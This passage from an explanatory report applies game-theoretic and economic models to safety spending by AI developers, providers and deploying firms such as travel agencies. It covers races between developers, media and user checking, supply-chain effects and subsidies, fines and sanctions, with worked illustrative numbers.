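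How high the cost of checking can rise before creators stop being safe depends on how people learn. *Trust or Check?* also simulates agents that learn from their own trial and error instead of copying others. In the base case, nearly all creators are unsafe once a check costs 2. If the agents try random strategies ten times as often, 56% of creators remain safe at that cost. If they learn faster and experiment less, safe creators have already disappeared when a check costs 1.

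### Reporters as regulators

Users could also leave the checking to journalists. In May 2024, Google changed its search engine's AI-written answers after news spread that one had suggested adding glue to pizza sauce. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) use this case in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* to introduce a model in which only reputation gives creators a reason to develop safe AI.

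Creators again choose between safe and unsafe systems. Users can always adopt, never adopt, or follow one of two news outlets, whose behavior is fixed. The careful outlet identifies a creator correctly with probability *q* and costs its readers something, while the careless one is free but guesses at random.

In one of the paper's examples, a user gains 0.4 from a safe system and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. The careful outlet is right 90% of the time and costs 0.05. Creators earn 0.4 per adoption and pay 0.2 for safety. The payoffs give the following pattern:

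- If most creators are unsafe, following the careful outlet limits a user's average loss to 0.13, compared with 0.8 for a user who adopts everything. Readership grows.
- Once more than about 63% of users follow the careful outlet, and the rest adopt everything, safe creators earn more than unsafe ones. Safety spreads.
- Once more than about 88% of creators are safe, readers do worse than users who adopt everything. They pay for the outlet, and its mistakes put them off some good products. Readership falls.
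- With fewer readers, unsafe creators earn more again, and the cycle starts over.

Good reporting therefore reduces demand for itself. Making the outlet free would not end the cycle, because its mistakes would still harm readers. They would stop following it when about 95% of creators were safe, instead of 88%. The outlet also has to be right at least 75% of the time. Below that, at these prices, unsafe creators would earn more than safe ones even if every user followed it.

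Some markets never begin to cycle. The example settles into a cycle if half the creators are safe at the start, but if only 45% are, it collapses until nobody makes or adopts safe AI. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixtures, and 38.6% of them collapsed. In their simulations of smaller populations, where a few users and creators always experiment, the market escaped from the collapsed state, but a market in which nobody experiments could stay there permanently.

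The model includes only harm to the user, and in it each user follows only one news outlet. Limited media coverage is probably a bigger obstacle to applying the model to deployers. Millions of people would be interested in a newspaper's investigation of Google, but hardly anyone would pay to read one about a small travel agency's chatbot.

### Where a deployer fits

A deployer may also choose between AI systems that handle safety differently. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a community that chooses between an AI that seeks the user's approval and one that weighs harm to others and sometimes refuses a request. The careful AI is less useful to the person asking, but people remember and discuss the harm that the other one does. Above a critical share of users, the careful AI almost certainly takes over, and below it the community drifts back to the approval-seeking one. The model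 makes the demanding assumption that users recognise failures and talk about them. If the careful AI's idea of harm differs from the community's, a takeover leaves people stuck with that AI.

| Model | Who chooses | Where a deployer could stand |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Developers: safe or unsafe work | A competitor for customers, with no final prize |
| *Trust or Check?* | Users: whether to use and check; creators: safe or unsafe systems | A user of its provider's model, and a creator to its own customers |
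| Correia da Fonseca and colleagues | Users: whether to adopt and whom to believe; creators: safe or unsafe systems | The same two places |
| Lewis-Sandy | Users: which of two AI systems to rely on | A buyer choosing between providers |

The race model's large dilemma zone doesn't carry over to deployers. It arises because one unsafe team can take the prize from everybody, whereas a travel agency can't win all future travel business by having the fastest chatbot. The long race is a better guide, though its illustrative safety cost is half of a firm's revenue when both firms are safe, and a filter would normally cost much less.

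Suppose a measure costs 5% of that revenue, so that *c* is 0.1 instead of 1, and nobody can detect which firms lack it. A chatbot accident rarely ruins the firm that deployed it, so *p_r* can stand for the share of earnings that a firm without the measure expects to lose to accidents. Under the formulas, firms are then better off if all adopt the measure whenever that share is above 5%. If going without the measure makes a firm 1.5 times as fast, adoption is risk-dominant only above 23%. If it makes the firm 1.1 times as fast, the threshold is about 10%. If it makes no difference to speed, the dilemma vanishes because both thresholds are 5%.

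In this model, deployers face a dilemma because customers leave for faster rivals. A measure that costs money but doesn't slow the product down spreads whenever it benefits the firms as a group. A measure that does slow it down, such as human approval, may not spread even if every firm would be better off if all of them adopted it. The model leaves out harm to customers, which could justify a measure that costs the firms more than it saves them.

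Conditional safety is harder to apply to agencies, because an agency can't easily see whether another agency's filter is running, let alone punish that agency for switching it off. In the race model, a team sees what its rival did in the last round.

*Trust or Check?* describes a deployer's relationship with its AI provider better than its relationship with its customers. An agency deals with the same provider every day and can review its own logs, so checking takes little effort, and its threat to leave is real if switching is easy. But a traveller who books only once can't punish the agency by staying away later, even if they check. With the penalty and costs used above, about 11% of customers have to check to discipline the agency if each deals with it ten times, and about 21% if each deals with it twice. If each deals with it only once, no number is enough. Corporate clients that book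 every week therefore contribute disproportionately to safety.

Some firms plan ahead instead of copying others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-maximising developers that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone, even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Planning ahead therefore doesn't end the race by itself. However, the model concerns a disaster shared by two leading developers, whereas a bad refund at one travel agency doesn't put other agencies out of business.

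### Numbers nobody has measured

None of these models takes its main numbers from firms. Han and colleagues turned to theory because data on the race were hard to get, and they chose *s* = 1.5 as an illustration. The accuracy of the media, the cost of a check and the chance of detection are also assumptions. Han notes in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) that data for estimating a technology's risk are usually scarce, especially early on. This lack of data is a serious gap because whether a rule helps or does harm depends on which side of a bound the market falls.

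The strength of imitation matters too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) found that a version of the race model best fit the behaviour of laboratory participants with an imitation strength of *β* = 0.01 and random changes of strategy 5% of the time. With this *β*, a player copies someone who earns 10 more with a probability of only 52%, compared with 73% in the earlier example. The value depends on the units in which payoffs are counted, and firms may behave differently from students or paid volunteers. If firms do imitate this weakly, the boundaries between the regions blur and markets contain a mixture of safe and unsafe firms for long periods.

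The pattern of contacts between firms is also unknown. Han reports that when some participants have far more connections and influence than others, private and collective interests conflict much less, and there is much less need for regulation.

Some of these numbers would be easy to find out. An agency could estimate its own *s* within a few weeks by delaying its chatbot's replies by 1.5 seconds for half its customers and counting how many of them book elsewhere. The risk of a rare accident is much harder to estimate.

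## Few large firms versus many small ones

In the fading market, where adoption fell to zero, the shared benefit of a safety measure did not affect any firm's decision because each firm was so small that it got back almost none of the benefit it created for the industry. A firm with a third of the market gets back about a third of that benefit, which can be enough to change its decision.

### What a firm gets back

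Take the same made-up mitigation, which costs 10 per unit of deployment and brings a private benefit of 4 and a shared benefit of 20. Assume again that the whole shared benefit goes to deployers and spreads evenly over all the deployment in the market. A firm with market share *s* runs a fraction *s* of that deployment, so it receives 20*s* of every 20 that it creates. It adopts if

4 + 20*s* > 10,

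which means *s* > 0.3. Other firms' choices don't appear in the condition. A firm with more than 30% of the market adopts whatever its rivals do, and a firm with less declines whatever they do.

| Market | Who adopts | Deployment covered | Average payoff per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | That firm | 100% | 14 |
| Three equal firms | All three | 100% | 14 |
| Four equal firms | Nobody | 0% | 0 |
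| One firm with 40%, many tiny ones | The large firm | 40% | 5.6 |
| A thousand equal firms | Nobody | 0% | 0 |

With four equal firms, each would lose 1 per unit by adopting alone, although each would gain 14 if all four adopted. Adding a fourth firm therefore moves this market from full adoption to none. The change would be less abrupt in a real market, where firms differ in their costs.

The firm with 40% of the market adopts the measure and earns 2 per unit, while its tiny rivals free ride and earn 8. If they used that advantage to take customers from the large firm, its share might fall below 30%, and then it would drop the measure.

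A larger market share gives a firm more reason to adopt a safety measure only if deployers get some of the shared benefit. If customers and deployers each got half of it, a firm would adopt only if it had at least 60% of the market. If deployers got less than 6 of the 20 in shared benefit, even a monopolist would decline. A scandal that puts travellers off all chatbots hurts the whole industry, so a large agency has some reason to prevent one. Wrong advice about bereavement fares mostly hurts the person who gets it, so a large airline has little more reason to prevent it than a small one.

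A large firm that adopts can also lead others to adopt. In the tipping market, an adopter earns 20*x* − 6 and a non-adopter 10*x*, where *x* is the share of deployment covered, and adoption spreads by itself above 60%. Suppose one firm has 40% of the market, another has 25% and the rest are tiny. The largest firm adopts, since it earns 2 instead of 0. The second then earns 7 by adopting and 4 by declining, so it adopts too. That brings adoption to 65%, and the tiny firms follow. If all the other firms were tiny, adoption would stop at 40%.

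### Fixed costs and empty pockets

So far the cost of the measure has risen in proportion to a firm's deployment, as the wages of human reviewers do. Many other costs are the same for a firm of any size. If a filter costs C$10,000 to set up, an agency with a million conversations a year pays C$10 per thousand conversations, while one with ten thousand pays C$1,000 per thousand.

A small firm may also have too little to lose for a safety measure to be worth its cost. In the earlier example, a measure costs C$10,000 a year and prevents an accident that would cost C$200,000. The accident has a 10% chance of happening each year, so a large agency saves C$20,000 a year on average by adopting the measure. An agency worth only C$50,000 would go bankrupt after the accident and leave the other C$150,000 unpaid. Its owners would save only C$5,000 a year on average, less than the measure costs, so they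 don't adopt it.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that pressure from investors probably pushes young companies that build advanced AI further below the efficient level of care about rare, very large accidents. A start-up that fails to grow as promised can lose its investors, so its managers worry about surviving the next year as well as winning the market. The argument concerns developers, but a small deployer that is short of cash has a similar reason to discount an accident that may never happen.

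A survey that finds more safety measures at large firms could reflect any of these effects, which have different remedies. A shared filter service would help with fixed costs, but it would not motivate a firm that expects to go bankrupt before it pays for its accidents.

### A supply chain with competing deployers

Tsoy works out how the number of deployers affects safety when they all rent a model from one provider. The travel agencies and the provider act in this order:

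1. The provider enters the market and decides how many examples to collect for safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for the model.
3. Each agency decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The agencies choose how much to sell.

Everyone looks ahead, so Tsoy solves the model from the last step backward.

The last step uses *Cournot competition*, a standard model in which firms choose quantities and the price settles at the level where customers buy everything on offer. An agency's price falls when it sells more, and falls by a fraction *γ* as much when a rival sells more. This fraction is the *substitutability* of their products. The agencies hardly compete when *γ* is near 0, and customers see their products as almost identical when it is near 1.

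Each agency negotiates its fees with the provider separately, taking the other agencies' deals as given. Under a flat subscription, the provider gets a fraction *φ* of the agency's gain from using the model, where *φ* is the provider's bargaining power.

Safety enters through each agency's cost per sale, apart from the fee:

cost per sale = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*.

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including accidents that no training can prevent. The second term is the cost of insufficient training, which falls as the number of safety examples, *n*, rises, at a rate set by the exponent *β*. The agency's own examples count in full towards *n*, but the provider's are less relevant to travel bookings, so *N* of them count as only *N*^*ρ*, with *ρ* between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, a hundred of the provider's examples count as ten of the agency's own.

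One more example lowers an agency's cost per sale by *βb*/*n*^(1+*β*). To turn this into profit, multiply by *A*, the profit an agency loses for each unit rise in its cost per sale. The agency stops collecting when the result equals the price of an example, *λ*, which happens at

*n* = (*βbA*/*λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)).

This is the agency's target. If the provider's examples already reach it, the agency adds none, and otherwise it makes up the difference.

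The number of agencies, *m*, enters the target through *A*:

*A* = *Mq* × 2(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / [(2 − *γ*)(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1))].

*M* is the size of the market, and *q* is each agency's sales per customer, which equal (1 − *a* − *w*)/(2 + *γ*(*m* − 1)), where *w* is what it costs the provider to run the model for one sale. With a substitutability of 0.5, and with sales and *A* in units of *M*(1 − *a* − *w*), the formula gives:

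| Agencies | Each agency's sales | Multiplier | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 1.07 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 0.19 |

An agency with many rivals sells less, so a saving on each sale is worth less to it. Lower costs also let an agency take customers from its rivals, which makes the saving worth more, and this effect grows with the number of rivals. The fall in sales has a much larger effect, however. If accident costs fall with the square root of the number of examples (*β* = 0.5), an agency with four rivals aims for 22% fewer examples than an agency with one rival, and an agency with nine rivals aims for 42% fewer.

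Making the agencies' products more alike has a similar effect up to a point. With five agencies, *A* falls from 0.50 when they hardly compete to 0.27 when substitutability is 0.8, then rises slightly as their products become almost identical.

Tsoy's main results assume the agencies are equal, but an appendix lets their costs differ. *A* is then proportional to each agency's sales. With *β* = 0.5, an agency that sells twice as much as a rival aims for 59% more examples, even though it gains nothing from protecting anyone else.

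### Why total safety can fall and then rise

The provider also gains from safety, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. Each example it collects improves every agency's chatbot, so the provider's reward grows with the number of agencies.

Tsoy proves the results in general and gives no numerical example. The table shows the pattern for illustrative values, with *β*, *ρ*, *γ* and *φ* all set to 0.5 and the remaining quantity that matters, *bM*(1 − *a* − *w*)/*λ*, set to 1,000. It assumes a flat subscription and that an example costs the provider a tenth of what it costs an agency. It counts safety training in examples of the agency's own kind.

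| Agencies | Provider's examples are worth | Each agency adds | Total per chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0 | 30.7 | 35.7 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 27.7 |
| 10 | 22.4 | 0 | 22.4 |
| 20 | 23.8 | 0 | 23.8 |

With two or five agencies, the provider's work does not make any chatbot safer. For each extra unit of examples the provider supplies, every agency collects one unit less, so the total stays at the agencies' target. That target falls as more agencies enter the market. At about nine agencies, the provider's examples reach the target and the agencies stop collecting. From then on, the total depends only on the provider and rises with the number of agencies that pay for the model.

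In this example, the total levels off below 26 however many agencies enter, so it never climbs back to 35.7. If the provider could collect data more cheaply, the total would start rising again with fewer agencies, and a market with many agencies could be safer than one with two. So a regulator can't tell from the number of deployers alone whether another entrant would make chatbots safer.

A fee per token (a short piece of text) raises an agency's cost for each sale, so the agency sells less. A flat subscription doesn't raise the cost of each sale, and it gives the provider more reason to invest. With five agencies in the example, the provider collects about 156 examples under a subscription and about 115 under a fee per token.

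### Too much safety for whom?

Tsoy finds that competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. In the example with five agencies, total profit would be highest if each agency aimed for 57% as many examples as it does. With ten agencies the figure is 40%. Part of an agency's gain from a safer chatbot is business taken from its rivals, which adds nothing to the industry's profit. If the agencies could agree on their safety spending, they would reduce it.

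An agreement would have the opposite effect in the market with four equal firms, where everyone would be better off if all of them adopted. The two models differ in how one firm's safety measures affect its rivals. In Tsoy's model, each agency trains its own chatbot on its own data, which doesn't help the other agencies and takes customers from them. In the market with four firms, each firm's measure protects the others. Whether competition leads to too little safety therefore depends on the kind of measure. Better answers about cancellations probably attract customers, while a filter that makes swindlers give up on the whole industry also helps the agencies that lack one.

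The provider has a different problem, because it pays the whole cost of its examples but receives only part of what they are worth. With five agencies it collects about 156 examples, although industry profit would be highest if it collected 625. The extra examples would cost the provider as much as 47 of an agency's examples and save the agencies 62.5 of their own in total. With a bargaining power of one half, the provider could recover only about 31 of that 62.5 through higher fees, so it doesn't collect them. Each agency would be willing to pay its part if the others did the same, but they bargain separately. The extra examples would not make the chatbots safer, since the agencies reach their target anyway, but they would lower the cost of reaching it.

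With ten agencies, the provider's choice does affect safety. Its examples are worth 22.4 to each agency, slightly more than the 20.8 that would maximise industry profit. *Market welfare*, Tsoy's term for industry profit plus customers' gains from cheaper products, would be highest at 28.8. The provider therefore invests too little only if one counts customers' gains.

Even market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers, except where the firm bears it through fines or lost reputation. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix. Suppose that avoidable accidents harm customers as much as they harm the agency, and that unavoidable ones don't harm customers at all. Under the appendix's formula, agencies then set their targets too low however many of them there are, and with five agencies the best target is about 55% above the one they choose. But Tsoy also points out that safer chatbots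 sell more trips, and more trips bring more of the accidents that training can't prevent. If those accidents harm customers enough, counting customers' harm lowers the best level of safety spending.

The model also excludes catastrophic harm, and Tsoy assumes that the AI is not useful enough to drive any firm out of the market. The more important assumption for deployers is probably that additional safety training never makes a chatbot slower or less useful. In the race model of Han and colleagues, most of the pressure to be unsafe came from speed, so Tsoy's results fit measures like training data better than they fit human approval. Tsoy also studies safety requirements, fines and subsidies, but the results above don't depend on them.

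### Competition and cutting corners

Tsoy finds that competition raises safety spending. This seems to contradict the usual warning that competition lowers it, which Bengio and colleagues give in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They add that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that there is little evidence on how well these work over the long term.

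The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), explains the mechanism more fully. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, cost an estimated $40 million, while answering one query was thought to cost a few cents. A company with the best model can therefore serve a large market cheaply, which can make a small lead, and any shortcut in testing that secures it, very valuable. According to the report, theory and studies of other industries suggest that firms in such markets invest too little in safety when competition is strong. Its example is early commercial aviation, where some airlines with thin profit margins skimped on safety procedures to keep fares low.

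The same report acknowledges that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. It also acknowledges that a company that releases risky models may damage its reputation enough to make caution the better business decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a civilisational disaster, also says that competition doesn't always reduce safety. Liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all change the effect of competition, so researchers have to establish it in each setting.

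Companies' own statements add little evidence. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes an e-book that warns that "some vendors may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive. Wolters Kluwer, which wrote the e-book, sells software and information to professionals. It markets its own software as responsible, so it has an interest in saying this about other vendors.

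Some of the disagreement comes from using different benchmarks. Tsoy compares the agencies' spending with what would be most profitable for the industry, while the safety reports focus on what would be best for society. Both can be right, since agencies can spend more than is most profitable for their industry and still less than their customers need. Tsoy also finds that each agency's target falls as rivals enter, which is much closer to the usual warning than the headline result is.

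The 2025 report's mechanism fits providers better than deployers. A travel agency that rents a model pays for each reply and has no training bill to spread over more customers. A traveller also gains nothing from other people using the same agency. The airlines are a closer comparison, because they bought aircraft built by others and competed on price. Safety at such a firm depends on whether its customers notice a lapse. In Tsoy's model the agency always pays for its accidents, through *b*. If customers can't tell a safe chatbot from an unsafe one and rarely claim compensation, *b* is close to zero, and the agencies collect almost no safety data however many of them compete.

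### Two firms that watch each other

Unlike a firm among hundreds, a firm with a single rival can make its own restraint depend on its rival's. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyzes when this keeps two AI developers from racing. Their model has no deployers, but it is the clearest treatment of restraint between two large firms.

Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm can race, or it can *pace*, which means staying level with safety research. If the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that ends their profits for good. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own progress and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. Express the risk from racing as a constant rate, which the paper calls the *effective hazard*. Three things can then happen:

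- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing is not.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the bounds are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. Relative to its current rate of profit, each firm's future is worth 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race, so both would rather pace. But if the rival races throughout and the leading firm slows down alone until the rival catches up, the leader gets 0.340. This is slightly less than if it had raced from the start, because it has given up its lead for a brief period of safety. Neither firm can end the race alone, though both would pace if each expected the other to.

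Each firm holds back because, if it sped up, its rival would race too. This deterrent works only if the rival notices in time, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a firm builds a model and when its rival can see it. For hazards between the two bounds, pacing can survive a short delay, but a long one lets a firm secretly build a lasting lead. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay.

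The model has only two firms, so it can't show how restraint changes when a third enters. But its mechanism suggests why restraint would be harder among many firms. Three large airlines could plausibly watch each other's chatbots and respond to a lapse, but one small travel agency that turned its safety filter back on would not change what hundreds of others did. For deployers, the nearest equivalent to the model's shared disaster might be a scandal so bad that a government bans chatbots from a whole industry.

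### What concentration costs

A few large firms may seem better than many small ones if large deployers adopt more safety measures and a large provider invests more in its model, but a market that depends on a single supplier can fail all at once.

Suppose 100 agencies use AI systems that each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, one agency a year has a failure, whether they all use the same supplier or each has its own. If the suppliers are separate and fail independently, at least one agency has a failure in about 63% of years, and its customers can go elsewhere. If all 100 use the same supplier, none has a failure in 99 years out of 100, and all of them do in the other year. Sharing a supplier is worse if a shared failure does more than 100 times the harm of a single one, which seems likely for hospitals or banks and less likely for travel agencies.

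Bengio and colleagues note that a small number of models already support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. They add that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they process information in similar ways, so an agency that buys from two providers may get less protection than it expects. Nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk, and the 2025 report found no established method for modelling how such a failure would spread.

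Splitting the market among more providers can also reduce safety investment. Tsoy argues in an appendix that extra providers would lower the fees and leave safety investment unchanged. But a provider's reward for safety comes from all the agencies it serves, so this seems to hold only if each provider keeps as many customers as before. In the earlier example with 20 agencies, a single provider brings every chatbot to 23.8 examples. If five providers served four agencies each and nothing else changed, each provider's data would be worth 10 examples, the agencies would raise that to 14.5, and the accident costs that training can reduce would be 28% higher.

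Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also make deployers less dependent on a few suppliers. The 2025 report points out that nobody can recall downloaded copies, so a flaw can persist wherever a deployer fails to update. A provider that hosts its own model can fix a flaw for every customer at once.

Large firms may also become careless because others depend on them. If a provider's collapse would cripple hospitals or banks, a government has reason to rescue it. A provider that expects a rescue has less to fear from its own mistakes. The 2025 report raises this concern about AI companies but describes the general evidence for the effect as mixed.

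Size can also bring influence over rules. A rule that costs every agency C$50,000 a year adds C$50 per thousand conversations for an agency that handles a million a year, and C$5,000 per thousand for one that handles ten thousand. A large agency might welcome such a rule for reasons that have little to do with safety. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who similarly warn that government intervention to slow AI development could mainly protect established developers. A rule could protect established companies and still prevent real harm, so a regulator would have to weigh the two effects case by case. Reducing concentration is also difficult because, as the 2025 report notes, dominant companies often buy the smaller firms that public money has helped to grow.

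*Lock-in*, or being tied to one supplier, has mixed effects on safety. An agency that has built its booking system around one provider's model can't easily leave, so the provider has less reason to act on its complaints. Under the formula described earlier for a deployer's recoverable losses, a switching cost of 1 halves what the agency can recover after an accident. But in Tsoy's appendix, if customers could switch at no cost, providers would undercut each other until none earned anything from serving them, and they would leave the market. Some difficulty in switching therefore lets providers earn the money that funds their safety work. An agency would do best if it could threaten to leave but not every other customer could, which is roughly the position of a very large client.

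## Subsidies, fines and voluntary commitments in the models

A government that wants more travel agencies to filter their chatbots can pay the ones that do or fine the ones that don't. Either policy changes *D*, the payoff advantage of adopting. In the three illustrative markets, *D* is −6 at every level of adoption (fading), 10*x* − 6 (tipping) or 4 − 10*x* (free-riding), where *x* is the share of firms that adopt.

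### Paying firms to adopt

A subsidy of *σ* per unit of deployment adds *σ* to *D*.

| Market | *D* with the subsidy | What the subsidy does | After it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | *σ* − 6 | More than 6 leads to full adoption | Adoption falls to 0% |
| Tipping | 10*x* − 6 + *σ* | More than 6 starts adoption from nothing | Adoption keeps growing if it has passed 60% |
| Free-riding | 4 − 10*x* + *σ* | 3 raises adoption from 40% to 70% | Adoption falls back to 40% |

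In the tipping market, the subsidy can be smaller if some firms have already adopted, because it only has to exceed 6 − 10*x*. At 40% adoption, a subsidy of a little over 2 is enough.

A small subsidy can cost more in total than a large one. At the copying speed used earlier, a subsidy of 7 takes almost ten years to raise adoption from 5% to 60%. A subsidy of 10 takes four and a half years and costs about 22% less in total, because the government stops paying it much sooner.

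If firms look ahead, a government guarantee might replace most of the spending. Suppose the government promises to cover any loss that adopters make while adoption is below 60%. If every firm believes this, every firm can adopt without risking a loss, and the government owes nothing because adoption has reached 100%. The guarantee fails if firms doubt that the government would pay, or if they only copy what has already worked for others.

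In the free-riding market, a subsidy of 3 raises the average firm's payoff from 8 to 11.9, not counting the subsidy. The government pays 2.1 per unit of deployment in the market, but 1.2 of that goes to the 40% of firms that would have adopted anyway, so each additional unit covered costs the government 7. When the subsidy ends, adoption drops from 70% to 63% after a year and to 50% after nearly four years.

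In the fading market, the subsidy has to stay above 6 per unit permanently. That can still be worthwhile, since full adoption is worth 14 per unit after the cost of the measure. The subsidy is a transfer to firms, so only the cost of delivering it is lost. If administration takes a fifth of the budget, the government spends 7.5 to deliver 6, and the loss is 1.5 per unit.

Large firms need a smaller subsidy because a firm with market share *s* gets back 20*s* of the shared benefit it creates. In the fading market, it adopts once the subsidy exceeds 6 − 20*s*, which is 1 for a firm with 25% of the market. Four equal firms would all adopt at just over 1, while a thousand equal firms would each need almost 6. If one firm has 25% and the rest are tiny, a single rate of just over 6 overpays the large firm by about 5 per unit, but at just over 1 only the large firm adopts. The cheapest scheme would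 give the biggest firm the lowest rate, which that firm would presumably oppose.

The government has to know which market it is in, but it can't tell from the rise in adoption under the subsidy, because a payment of 7 raises adoption from a low level in all three. If adoption has reached 70% when the payment stops, a year later it would be about 73% in the tipping market, 63% in the free-riding market and 53% in the fading market. Ending the subsidy in one region first would therefore be an inexpensive way to find out which market it is.

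The government also has to count the firms that enforce a safety policy, not all the firms that have one. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 firms had a policy but only 20 enforced it. A government that counted policies would conclude that a tipping market had passed 60% and stop paying, and the 20 firms would then start to give up enforcement.

### Fining firms that do not

Suppose a regulator catches a firm without the measure with probability *q* and fines it *F* per unit of deployment. The expected fine is *qF* per unit, which raises *D* as much as a subsidy of that size would. To start adoption in the fading or tipping market, *qF* must exceed 6. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, *F* must exceed 60.

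If the regulator also wrongly fines adopters with probability *e*, the incentive to adopt falls to (*q* − *e*)*F*. With *q* at 10% and *e* at 2%, the fine must exceed 75 for firms to adopt.

As with accidents, a small firm may have too little to lose for a fine to work. For an agency with a million conversations a year, the fine must exceed C$60,000 (if a unit is a thousand conversations and the amounts are in Canadian dollars). If the agency is worth only C$50,000, raising the fine above that makes no difference to it, but more inspections would.

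A subsidy of 7 gives firms the same incentive as a fine of 70 with a 10% chance of detection, but firms receive the subsidy and pay the fine. The amounts below are for a market with 100 units of deployment.

| | Subsidy of 7 | Fine of 70, one offender in ten caught |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Firms without the measure |
| At 20% adoption | Government pays out 140 | Government collects 560 |
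| At 80% adoption | Government pays out 560 | Government collects 140 |
| At 100% adoption | Government pays out 700 | Government collects nothing |
| Running costs | Checking that recipients really use the measure | Inspecting firms for as long as the rule lasts |

Fines cost little to impose once most firms comply. But they make AI less profitable to use, and Tsoy points out that this might slow its adoption.

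Collecting a fine also costs money, and several general models of cooperation count only that cost. In *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), an institution pays either to reward each cooperator or to punish each defector, and picks whichever is cheaper in total. If rewarding and punishing one firm cost the same, the institution should reward while fewer than half of firms adopt and punish once more than half do. If punishing a firm costs twice as much, perhaps because of legal fees, the switch should come at two-thirds. The same rule appears in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* (2025) and in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (2022), which calls the mixture "carrot and stick".

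All three papers assume that the institution knows how many firms cooperate. With 20 true adopters among 100 firms and an incentive of 7 per firm, rewarding the adopters costs 140 and punishing the other 80 firms costs 560. A regulator that mistakenly counted 80 firms with written policies as adopters would choose punishment, expecting it to cost 140.

Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for how large the incentive must be when chance plays a part. If adopting leaves a firm 6 worse off and there are *N* firms, the population adopts for at least a share *ω* of the time in the long run if the incentive is at least

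6 + ln(*ω*/(1 − *ω*)) / ((*N* − 1)*β*),

where *β* is the strength of imitation. With 100 firms and a target of 90%, the incentive must be 6.2 if *β* is 0.1. If *β* is 0.01, the value that best fit the laboratory participants in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, it must be 8.2. A regulator that pays just over 6 because the arithmetic says so could be disappointed if firms pay little attention to each other's profits.

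### Paying the provider or the deployer

When deployers rent their model, a government can subsidise safety work by either side, and the wrong choice can achieve nothing. In Tsoy's model, the safety of each chatbot depends on the agencies' own target if they add examples of their own, and on the provider's work if they don't. The illustrative figures used earlier show the difference:

- With five agencies, each chatbot has safety training worth 27.7 examples. Halving the provider's costs leaves this unchanged, because every agency cuts its own collection to match. Halving the agencies' costs raises it to 44.
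- With ten agencies, the provider does all the work, and the total is 22.4. Halving the provider's costs raises it to 29.5. A subsidy to the agencies does nothing until it covers about a tenth of their costs.

With five agencies, the subsidy to the provider leads it to collect 625 examples, the number that maximises the industry's profit. The subsidy isn't necessarily wasted, because the agencies save money even though their chatbots are no safer. Tsoy suggests that the regulator could recover part of it by taxing the firms that benefit.

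With five agencies, a fine that doubled the avoidable cost of accidents would also raise the total from 27.7 to 44. However, the agencies would pay for it, and these results assume perfect enforcement.

### Rewards and sanctions in the AI race

Firms can also reward and punish each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds this to the two-team race, in which a team that skips precautions moves *s* times as fast. A *punishing* team takes precautions and slows down any rival that doesn't, for example by reporting it to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate. A *rewarding* team speeds up a rival that takes precautions, for example by sharing staff or knowledge. A team that punishes or rewards a rival also slows down somewhat itself.

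When *s* = 1.5, a safe team moves at speed 1 and an unsafe one at 1.5. Without sanctions, the dilemma zone covers disaster risks from 0.33 to 0.78. If a sanction slows both teams by 0.5, the upper bound falls to 0.72. If it slows them by 1, which stops the punishing team, the bound falls to 0.60. If it slows them by 1.5, neither team can finish, the bound falls to 0.33, and the dilemma disappears. Sanctions can work even when they slow the punisher as much as the offender, because the unsafe team's only advantage is reaching the prize first.

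Sanctions that slow the punisher slightly and its rival a lot can also push firms into precautions that cost more than they are worth, which Han and colleagues call *over-regulation*. Suppose punishing cuts a safe team's speed from 1 to 0.7 after the first round, and its unsafe rival's from 1.5 to 0.5. The punishing team then wins the prize. Punishing teams take over even if the risk of disaster is only 10%, where teams would earn about 35% more if they all skipped precautions.

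If harm to outsiders is also counted, precautions can be worth taking at a risk of 25%, so a sanction that looks like over-regulation may protect the public.

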